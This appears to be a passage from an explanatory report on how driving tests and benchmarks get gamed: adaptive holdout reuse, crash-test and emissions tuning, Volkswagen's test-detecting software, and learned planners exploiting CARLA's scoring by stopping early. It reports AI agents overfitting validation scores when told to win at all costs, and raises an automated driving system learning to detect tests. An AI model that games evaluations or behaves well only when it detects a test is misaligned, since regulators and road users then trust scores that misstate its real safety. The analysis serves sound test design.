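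Developers can inflate a score much further if they use each result to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so any predictor would be right about 50% of the time on new cases. They selected 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined them into a predictor that scored over 63% on the hidden cases. An ADS developer could do the same unintentionally by trying hundreds of small settings and keeping each one that slightly raised the hidden score.

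The number of attempts can be very large. By 2024, the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Its organisers acknowledged the risk of reusing the tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

### Limiting what each attempt reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which gives developers as little information about the hidden cases as it can. For a driving test, it could work like this:

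1. The tester measures a version's pass rate on public scenarios and on hidden scenarios of the same kind.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which the tester blurs with random noise, the developer receives only the public rate. This confirms that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the developer receives the hidden rate, again with noise, and the tester deducts one from a fixed budget.
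4. When the budget runs out, the tester stops answering until there are new hidden scenarios.

Versions that improve in a general way use up little of the budget, because their two rates stay close. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the false 63%. But to guarantee that 100 answers stay within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the proof would require about 5.5 million hidden scenarios, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's values for direct use, and looser settings worked in their experiment with 10,000 hidden cases. A track test with 200 scenarios could use the procedure but could not rely on the guarantee.

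*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for the public rankings in machine learning competitions. The organiser releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, a developer whose versions scored 80%, 81%, 79% and 84% would be told 80%, 80%, 80% and 84%. This keeps the developer from using small, lucky gains to guide later versions. With k attempts on n test cases, the error in an ordinary ranking can grow with √(k/n), while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n. Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the rule to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition. The rankings barely changed, so the rule seems to do little harm to honest participants.

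The Ladder does not remove the 7 points of luck in the earlier example. Blum and Hardt prove that any method of tracking the best of k versions on n cases can have an error of around √(log(k)/n), even if the developer chose all the versions in advance. To remove the luck, the tester has to run the top-scoring version on fresh scenarios, where its expected score is 80% again.

The rule is also weaker when one developer can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed to control the error rises in proportion to the number of accounts. An approval body would therefore have to count attempts by everyone working on the same system, including suppliers and subsidiaries.

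Reporting detailed results causes a similar problem. A driving test might report collisions, rule-breaking, progress and comfort separately, and each extra criterion creates new ways for a version to be the best so far. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language model benchmarks that each had five to ten criteria. In one set of attacks, they saw the results of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every criterion. The gap between reused and held-out scores, averaged over the benchmarks, reached about 8 points in the worst tenth of trials, compared with about 4 points when they saw only new overall records. The attacks used thousands of submissions, far more than a road authority is likely to allow, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A tester can avoid most of the problem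 by reporting only a pass or fail, but developers then learn less about what to fix.

Heavily reused tests have stayed more reliable in practice than worst-case theory suggests. When researchers built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new images, not to reuse. Allouah and Duchi note that the models' relative progress mostly carried over to the new tests in such studies, and that a review of over 100 Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting, meaning scores that depend on quirks of the particular test cases. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule. These findings are only partly reassuring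 for driving, because a licensing test has to predict how often a system will fail, not just which system is better, and because roads differ from test scenarios.

Experiments with AI agents that do machine learning research show that access to the hidden material matters a great deal. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, the agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on held-out data. A few hundred honest attempts may therefore harm a driving test less than one leaked set of scenarios would.

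### Three things that people call gaming

People may say a developer gamed a test when the system improved in general, improved only on the test, or detected that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. These three cases have very different effects on the road.

A tester should want improvements that carry over to situations outside the test. Suppose a system brakes late in a test where a child steps out from behind a van. The developers find that it ignores partly hidden people and retrain it on many such cases. The system now also handles cyclists behind hedges.

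Narrow tuning makes a system better in the tested conditions and little better anywhere else. Tesla's automatic emergency braking, a driver assistance feature, is a possible example. Cars built after October 2016 initially lacked it, and the update that added it worked only up to 28 mph, compared with 90 mph on earlier cars. The Drive's *Tesla Gets Partial Credit from Consumer Reports for Partial Automatic Braking* links the limit to the speed that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety required. The article also calls the 28 mph version a stepping stone, so Tesla may have just restored the lower speeds first. Either way, passing a test at 28 mph would provide no evidence about braking at 40 mph.

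A learning algorithm can fit itself to exactly what a test measures, even if nobody intends it to. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a benchmark that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but checks the car's position only after 3 and 5 seconds. A planner trained on that score could stray between those two moments without lowering its score. The researchers therefore trained their planner with a check at every second from 1 to 5.

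Test detection means that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions laboratories. In the 1,000-class model, narrow tuning reduces road failure from 10% to 9.5%, but test detection leaves it at 10% because even the 50 tested classes are no safer on the road. An ADS might also learn to detect tests by accident, if it trained on a test track and came to associate the track's markings with sudden hazards.

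A tester can tell these apart by changing the scenarios and the setting separately:

| | Published scenarios at the test site | New scenarios at the test site | Published scenarios on ordinary roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement that carries over | Better | Better | Better |
| Narrow tuning | Better | Little change | Better |
| Test detection | Better | Possibly better | No change |

New scenarios alone may not reveal that a system can tell when it is being tested, since a system that recognises the track can drive carefully in all of them. The tester also has to remove the signs that a test is under way, or compare the results with how the system drives on ordinary roads.

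### When teaching to the test is harmless

Fixing the 50 published classes made the road slightly safer, which partly supports the common objection that preparing for a good test does no harm because whoever prepares at least learns what is on it. But the score stopped being evidence about the other 950 classes, and that matters more for a licence than for a consumer rating.

Publishing a test can be better than keeping it secret. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares tests with police speed checks. When there are few police, announcing where they are at least stops speeding on those roads. Secrecy works better when there are many police or fines are high, because drivers then obey the law everywhere.

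The same reasoning applies to the 1,000-class model. Suppose fixing a class costs the developer c, and leaving a tested class unfixed costs L in penalties or delay. If the tester announces the 50 classes, the developer fixes them whenever c is less than L. If the tester picks 50 at random and keeps them secret, each class has a 5% chance of being in the test, so the developer fixes all 1,000 when c is less than L/20 and none when it is more. Secrecy therefore reduces road failure to 0 when c is below L/20. When c is between L/20 and L, secrecy leaves road failure at 10%, while announcing the classes would reduce it to 9.5%. The tester can make secrecy work at higher values of c by using more hidden classes or by making failure more costly. With 200 hidden classes, the developer would fix everything as long as c stayed below L/5.

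For a high score to remain good evidence after developers have done all they can to raise it, the test has to meet four conditions:

- The scenarios cover the whole situation space, or the tester draws them at random from it after development has stopped, in proportion to how often they occur on the road.
- The pass criterion counts everything that matters, so that worse driving never earns a better score.
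- The system cannot tell a test from ordinary driving.
- There are enough scenarios, and few enough attempts, that luck has little effect on the result.

A fixed, published test that covers only a small part of the possible driving situations does not meet the first condition. Training for it can still be harmless if every fix carries over fully to the situations the test leaves out, but the tester can check this only with scenarios the developers have not seen.

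## What carmakers did when crash and emissions tests became targets

Carmakers have designed cars around published tests for decades, and in a few cases researchers later checked how the same cars performed outside the test. The clearest check comes from crash testing. A crash test measures how well a car protects people, not how well it is driven, but it gives carmakers incentives similar to those a driving test gives ADS developers.

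### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has run a frontal crash test since 1995 in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every model earned the top rating, "good". But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only the front corner hits something, such as a tree. So in 2012 IIHS added a test in which the car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only 25% of its width, on the driver's side. The impact largely misses the structure that absorbs the energy of a wider crash, so the passenger compartment must withstand more. At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% earned a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

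Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by mid-2016, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. The manufacturers most often strengthened the passenger compartment, sometimes by using a different material or adding a few millimetres of thickness.

IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches (33 cm) further into the passenger compartment than the driver-side test had, and its door opened. The difference for the Nissan Rogue was 10 inches, and a door pillar tore off.

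When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw different structures on the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up substantially worse on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers had probably strengthened the driver's side in ways that were not visible. Inspection was therefore not enough to find the problem. Finding it by inspection would be even harder in an ADS, because a trained neural network has no part that an assessor can match to a particular scenario.

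Some of the difference has innocent explanations. IIHS had picked vehicles that did well on the driver's side, so luck alone would make the passenger side look slightly worse. Cars are also asymmetrical, since the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the floor in front of the driver. IIHS considers the differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V small enough to be normal variation. The Buick Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and it missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. But these explanations can't plausibly account for an extra 10 or 13 inches. Narrow tuning probably explains the difference in about four of the seven vehicles.

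IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, the CR-V and the RAV4. Both would have earned good ratings, with little difference between the sides, so the RAV4's right side was not weak in general. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, explained that carmakers design many models for a global market, and that countries where people drive on the left run the 40% test on the right side of the car, where their drivers sit. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left side. The results fit this explanation well, but two vehicles are too few to prove it.

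IIHS did not treat this as cheating. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. That was sensible because every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger. But the rating was no longer good evidence of how well a car protected its front passenger, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

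### When the passenger's side began to count

In October 2017 IIHS published its first official passenger-side ratings, and it made a good or acceptable one a condition of its highest award for 2018. Results improved, though unevenly:

| Published | Vehicles tested on the passenger's side | Number tested | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (research only) | Small SUVs | 7 | 1 |
| 2017 | Midsize cars | 13 | 10 |
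| 2018 | Small SUVs | 7 | 5 |
| 2019 | Pickups | 11 | 3 |

The figures for 2017 come from IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), and those for 2018 from Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The two rounds of small SUV tests give the fairest comparison, although they covered different models. Pickups lagged behind. Most had a good driver-side rating by 2019, but Automotive World reports that five of the 11 pickups tested were rated marginal on the passenger side and one was rated poor. By 2023, almost every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

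Some carmakers acted before the new rating existed. IIHS had announced in 2016 that it might add one, and many of the midsize cars in the 2017 test already had improved passenger airbags. Mueller thought these were designed for the IIHS test and for another that the government was considering. A tester can therefore get some improvement just by giving carmakers good reason to expect that it will test a neglected area. The two sides of a car still did not always match. In the Mazda 6, which earned a good rating overall, the crash pushed the structure in by 9 inches on the passenger's side and 5 on the driver's.

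### The lives these tests saved

Cars that carmakers designed around IIHS tests protected people better in real crashes. In the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003, a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) compared these ratings with federal data on crashes between 2000 and 2009. It adjusted for the driver's age and gender and the vehicle's type and weight, and found that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal. Every car in the study had side airbags, so these reductions are in addition to any benefit from the airbags themselves.

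The benefit from the small overlap test looks smaller. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant. But federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths, and the rating made no difference in other crashes, a 12% reduction overall would mean that the risk of death was about 48% lower in small overlap crashes. This is only a rough estimate, and cars with good ratings may be safer for other reasons too.

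Crash ratings also lose information when they sort measurements into a few grades. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* found that every crash measurement it examined was related to drivers' risk of death, even though at least 75% of the vehicles were already within the "good" limit for most of the measurements. It also estimated that 10 cm less intrusion at the pillar between the front and rear doors was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. A driving test that records only whether the vehicle avoided a collision would also lose information about how much room the vehicle had left.

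### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Crash ratings at least improved protection where IIHS measured it. In European emissions testing, much of the improvement in official figures did not occur on the road. The EU limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so drivers can check the official figure against the amount of fuel they buy.

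The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, tracked the gap between official and road emissions using data on about 1.3 million vehicles. Its *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) found that road emissions exceeded official values by about 8% for cars registered in 2001 and by 39% for those registered in 2017. Over the same period, average official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*. Together, these figures imply that road emissions fell from about 184 to 165 g/km. Official emissions therefore fell by 51 g/km and road emissions by about 18 g/km, so nearly two-thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

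An unrealistic laboratory test would explain a constant gap but not a growing one. Traffic may have become heavier, or drivers may have used air conditioning more. Carmakers could also have added technology that helps more in the laboratory. Switching the engine off when the car stops saves fuel in a city, but it saves more in a test with long stops than on a motorway. The gap grew much less in the United States, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, a reprint of a 2017 ICCT press release. ICCT linked this to independent testing of American cars on the road, which suggests much of the European growth came from how carmakers prepared for the test.

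The EU began to phase in a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance driven. In the European Commission's first results from these meters, cars registered in 2021 exceeded their official emissions values on the road by 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used later data on about 8 million cars and found a gap, excluding plug-in hybrids, of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The new test is clearly better than the old one, but the gap has started to grow again.

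Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap because their official figure depends on how much owners are assumed to drive on electricity. The laboratory measures emissions with a full battery and with an empty one, and the two results are weighted by an assumed share of electric driving, which rises with the car's electric range. For example, if a car emits nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on its engine, an assumed electric share of 85% gives an official figure of 24 g/km, but the car emits an average of 120 g/km if the actual share is 25%. The carmaker can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not owners charge it.

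The newest official dataset, from the European Environment Agency, covers about 9 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024. In it, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km on the road, against 24 g/km officially, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but ICCT's analysis of slightly older cars found a similar gap, with road emissions about five times the official figure in 2023. For all cars with a combustion engine, including plug-in hybrids, Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023 while road emissions fell by 1%.

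The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025, which should have raised official emissions. But in models that carmakers upgraded, a longer electric range offset three-quarters of the rise, according to T&E's *Still smoking*. T&E counts this as better technology encouraged by a better test, which is fair if owners charge their cars. Correcting a test becomes politically harder once companies have built products around its flaws. T&E reports that carmakers want to cancel a further correction due in 2027, and *"Greenwash:" European lawmakers want to delay more realistic emissions reporting for hybrids* (Hill, 2026) describes an attempt in the EU to postpone it.

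### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen went further than tuning. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, than the law allowed. The test is easy to detect because the car's wheels turn on rollers at speeds set by a published schedule while nobody moves the steering wheel. ICCT helped uncover the scandal, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

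Changing the speed schedule in the laboratory might not have exposed the software, because it could still have detected that the car was on rollers. Investigators needed measurements from ordinary driving.

An ADS could detect a test far more easily than a diesel engine could. It usually computes its position to within a metre or less, which is enough to identify any test track in the country.

### Signs of narrow tuning

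An assessor rarely knows what a developer intended, but can look for differences in performance that general skill would not produce.

One such sign is a difference in performance between situations that should be about equally difficult. For an ADS, the assessor could have a child step out from the left instead of the right, or move the same cut-in to another stretch of road. The assessor should match the time to collision across versions, because where traffic keeps to the right, a child coming from the left usually has further to walk and is visible for longer. A bad result in the untested version is not enough evidence by itself, because the system may do just as badly in the tested one. Gray (2018) reported that the Ford Explorer was one of two midsize SUVs out of eight that rated poor on the passenger's side in 2018. But according to FenderBender, its structure was also poor on the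 driver's side, so it was weak in this kind of crash on both sides.

Performance may also drop sharply just outside the tested range. In 2021 IIHS introduced a tougher side test, in which a 4,200-pound barrier strikes the car at 37 mph, with 82% more energy than in the original test. All 20 vehicles in IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) had good ratings in the old test, so its ratings no longer distinguished between them. In the new test, one was rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. These lower ratings do not prove that carmakers had tuned the vehicles narrowly to the old test, because any car does worse in a harder crash, and the new barrier also bends around the car's door pillar more like a real SUV does. Most of the 18 vehicles in IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* did well.

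To tell a cliff from an ordinary decline, an assessor needs several tests close to the original and an estimate of how fast performance should fall. Suppose an ADS takes 0.3 seconds to react to a pedestrian and then brakes at 8 m/s². It needs about 16.2 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 19.2 from 55 km/h, so if it stops with 5 metres to spare in the official test at 50 km/h, it should still stop with about 2 metres to spare at 55. If it instead hits the pedestrian at 55 km/h without braking, the longer stopping distance doesn't account for the failure. Tesla's 28 mph limit on automatic braking was a cliff of this kind, though possibly a temporary one. Euro NCAP now varies its test conditions in response to tuning, which makes cliffs harder to hide.

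Carmakers may improve performance only where tests exist. IIHS's original 40% frontal test had a dummy in the driver's seat but none in the back. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023) reports that in cars from model year 2007 onwards, belted people in the rear face a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. This is because carmakers had improved belts and airbags only in the front, not because the rear seats had become more dangerous. When IIHS added a rear dummy, only four of 13 midsize SUVs earned a good rating, although all 13 did well on the original front-seat criteria. IIHS later adjusted its method, which lowered one of the four to acceptable.

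An assessor can look for the same pattern in an ADS by running an old and a new version of the software in both tested and untested situations. For example, a test might cover cyclists at junctions but not on straight roads. If the failure rate with cyclists falls from 8% to 1% at junctions but stays at 8% on straight roads, the developer has probably targeted the test. The developer may have a good reason, as carmakers did for protecting drivers before passengers. The assessor still has to use the 8% failure rate to judge how the software handles cyclists on straight roads, whatever the test score.

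## What happened when driving benchmarks became targets for learned drivers

A learned driver is a system that learns to drive from data, usually by imitating people or a computer program that already drives well. Many researchers publish their code, so anyone can rerun the same system with one change, such as blanking out its cameras or replacing a pedestrian with a deer. By contrast, IIHS had to crash more cars to make such comparisons. The evidence on learned drivers is therefore unusually detailed, although all of it comes from recordings and simulation.

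### Planners that did well without cameras

In 2023 many research groups tested their planners on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. A planner is the part of a system that chooses the car's path. At each moment in a recording, the planner received the sensor data and proposed a path for the next three seconds. The researchers measured how far this path was from the human driver's and how often it would have led to a collision.

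In open-loop evaluation, the planner never controls the car, so the car stays on the human driver's path however bad the planner's proposals are. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives the car and has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner with no camera or lidar (laser scanner). Its only input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They call the planner an impractical toy, but its paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD collided in 0.14% of cases and their planner in 0.19%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

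The toy did well because the car's motion already contains the human's response to the scene. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver has started to brake at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian. Over the next three seconds it will cover

10 × 3 − ½ × 3 × 3² = 16.5 metres

if the braking stays constant. A planner that knows only the speed and the braking can predict this exactly, without any information about the pedestrian. The command gave away part of the answer too. By convention, researchers set it to "left" if the recorded car went on to move more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds.

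In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment without the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. They also measured how often the proposed path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Crossed the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
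| Car's own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, with cameras and the car's motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, with cameras and the car's motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

VAD had learned to rely far more on its speed reading than on its cameras. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, but its paths stayed close to the human driver's. When they instead halved the speed reading, its average error rose to 3.19 metres.

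Part of the reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually good enough. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the same weakness in a simpler test, in which a car approaches a green light. The car can drive through without changing speed, so passing the test doesn't show whether it detected the light. A useful test has to make the car do something it would not otherwise have done.

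Real cars measure their own speed, so it is sensible to let a planner use that measurement, and doing so doesn't imply that researchers were cheating. But once planners had that input, a good score was no longer evidence that they used the cameras.

Li and colleagues also found that improving one measure could worsen another. UniAD's final step moved its planned path away from other road users. This cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share of paths that crossed the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The step looked like an improvement because published comparisons didn't include road-edge crossings.

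The opposite happened when they trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the layout of the road. It crossed the road edge less often (2.60% instead of 4.26%), and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But a developer who looked only at the two usual measures would have rejected this training. The planner's average distance from the human path grew from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and its overall collision rate rose because turns were only 13% of the test.

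*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are not meaningless, that their problems come from the choice of test data and measures, and that they speed up development. This is partly right, since harder recordings and a road-edge measure would have exposed much of what Li and colleagues found. But no choice of recordings can show whether a planner recovers from its own errors, because each new plan starts from the recorded car's position, not from where the planner's earlier errors would have put the car.

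### What NAVSIM changed

NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, still uses real recordings but no longer rewards a planner for copying the human. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, describe how it works. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation moves the car along it while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

no at-fault collision × stays on drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

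where each part runs from 0 to 1. A path that gets zero for either of the first two parts gets zero overall. UniAD's final step would therefore cost points whenever it pushed the car off the road.

The formula still involves a judgement about how much progress matters. A car that stands still when it could safely have moved may get full marks for everything except progress, scoring 7/12, or 58 out of 100. Other road users don't react to the planner, so a recorded car will not brake if the planned path cuts in front of it. Because the planner makes only one decision per test, its errors cannot build up over a drive.

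Developers have already made this score a training target. The planner in *DriveDPO* learned from the same five components. Ling and colleagues use NAVSIM alongside three closed-loop benchmarks, which is reasonable because NAVSIM has real camera images, while in the closed-loop benchmarks the planner's actions affect what happens next.

### The driving score that rewarded stopping

The closed-loop benchmarks mostly run in CARLA, an open-source simulator with virtual towns and traffic that reacts. CARLA has a public leaderboard, where systems drive secret routes. Version 2.0 used long routes, and those that CARLA supplied averaged about 9 km for training and 12 km for validation, with around 100 scenarios per route.

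A system's driving score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty started at 1, and each infraction multiplied it by a fixed factor, such as 0.7 for running a red light or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

Suppose a system runs one red light every 2 km on a 10 km route. If it finishes, it has five infractions and scores 100 × 0.7⁵, or about 17. If it stops for good after 5.6 km, it has completed 56% of the route with an average of 2.8 infractions and scores 56 × 0.7^2.8, or about 21, which is four points more than it would score by finishing.

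This happens because each kilometre adds the same amount to route completion but multiplies the score earned so far by the same fraction. If that fraction is I, the score is highest when the system stops after −1/ln(I) kilometres. In the example, I is √0.7, or 0.84, which gives 5.6 km. The formula does not include route length, so the same system should also stop at 5.6 km on a 100 km route.

The calculation assumes that infractions build up smoothly. If they instead occur at random at the same average rate, the incentive to stop early is weaker but still exists. Finishing scores about 22 points, while stopping at 6.7 km, the best stopping point, scores about 25.

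In *CarLLaVA* (June 2024), Renz, Chen and colleagues reported this flaw and used it. Their system won the leaderboard's 2024 challenge for systems that drive from sensors without a detailed map. They had programmed it to stop after 2,100 metres, once it was steering nearly straight, so that it would not block a junction. It completed 18% of the distance and scored 6.87 out of 100. Stopping after 1,300 metres had scored 3.93.

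The winning score was also partly luck. When Renz and colleagues later submitted the same system three more times, it averaged 5.87, only 0.7 points above the runner-up's 5.18. A version that stopped after 2,400 metres averaged 5.8, so the choice between the two distances made no measurable difference.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), whose system was the runner-up, calculated in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* where it should stop to exploit the flaw. They estimated that each kilometre multiplied its penalty by 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km, and in practice they stopped it after 1.5 km. On CARLA's public validation routes, the system scored 0.96 when it tried to finish and 5.10 when it stopped early, after driving a sixth of the distance.

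Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entry was stopping early, on purpose or not, because none had completed much more than 18% of the distance. This inference is a little too strong, since a car can also fail to finish because it gets stuck. But CARLA, which organises the leaderboard, did write that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their systems. It said this went against the "spirit of the leaderboard" and changed the scoring formula from March 2025.

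The new penalty, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

1 / (1 + sum of the infraction coefficients)

with a coefficient of 0.4 for each red light and 1.0 for each collision with a pedestrian. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, a normalised score that bases the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of their total. Both remove the incentive in the example:

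| Scoring rule | Finishing the 10 km | Stopping at 5.6 km |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.0 | 17 | 21 |
| Normalised score | 84 | 47 |
| CARLA 2.1 | 33 | 26 |

The three rules assign scores of 17, 84 and 33 to the same driving, so a driving score means little unless the reader knows which version of the formula produced it. CARLA advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

Under the new rule, driving on always raises the score as long as infractions come at a steady rate, but it may lower the score if a system can tell that something difficult lies ahead. A car that has driven 90% of a route perfectly has 90 points. If it goes on and hits a pedestrian, it finishes with 50. Secret routes make it hard to plan where to stop, but a system could still learn to stop when it approaches a type of junction that it usually gets wrong. On a real road, that might well be the right decision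 if the car stopped somewhere safe and called for help. Testers should decide in advance how much credit such a stop deserves.

### Short routes and familiar hazards

The best systems scored below 7 out of 100 on the long routes, so the scores did little to separate good systems from bad ones. Bench2Drive, another 2024 benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazard, such as a cut-in or a construction site. It reports a success rate as well as the driving score. The success rate is the share of routes that a system finishes in time with no infractions, so a system can't raise it by stopping early.

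Scores rose quickly. UniAD succeeds on 16% of the routes. TransFuser++, which Zimmerlin and colleagues entered in the CARLA challenge, reached 67% in December 2024. BLUE reached 76% in June 2026, with a driving score of 90.6.

Some of this rise came from better training demonstrations. Most of the leading systems learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the positions of all road users directly from the simulator and succeeds on 92% of the routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues' system doubled the previous best success rate, which they partly credit to PDM-Lite. They also describe Bench2Drive as a kind of training benchmark, because the systems have already driven in its towns. The systems have also encountered the same types of hazard before, though not the exact test routes.

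Longest6 v2, a benchmark with 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, gives an idea of how far the skill extends. Ling and colleagues collected results on both:

| System | Bench2Drive success | Bench2Drive driving score | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 67% | 84 | 23 |
| SimLingo | 67% | 85 | 22 |
| HiP-AD | 69% | 87 | 7 |
| CriticVLA | 73% | 88 | 34 |
| BLUE | 76% | 91 | 36 |

Scores on longer routes will be lower because infractions compound. A system that handles 76% of hazards would get through ten in a row only about 6% of the time, if each were independent. But this doesn't explain why HiP-AD beats TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive's short routes yet scores less than a third as much as TransFuser++ on long ones. HiP-AD also completes less of the distance on the long routes, 56% against 71%. A buyer who relied on Bench2Drive would have picked the worse of the two systems for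 longer drives.

BLUE's improvement did carry over. BLUE builds on SimLingo, which generates a short text about the scene before it acts. Ling and colleagues found that the text clearly helped on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes and clearly hurt on 23.6%. They trained a small add-on to decide when SimLingo should generate text, using about 400 training routes on which they had compared SimLingo's success with and without the text. The add-on raised Bench2Drive success by 9 points and the Longest6 v2 driving score from 22 to 36, although they had trained it on neither benchmark's test routes. The system still gave way correctly 50% of the time, and the rise in the average came from other skills, such as emergency braking and overtaking.

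### Fail2Drive: the same road with one change

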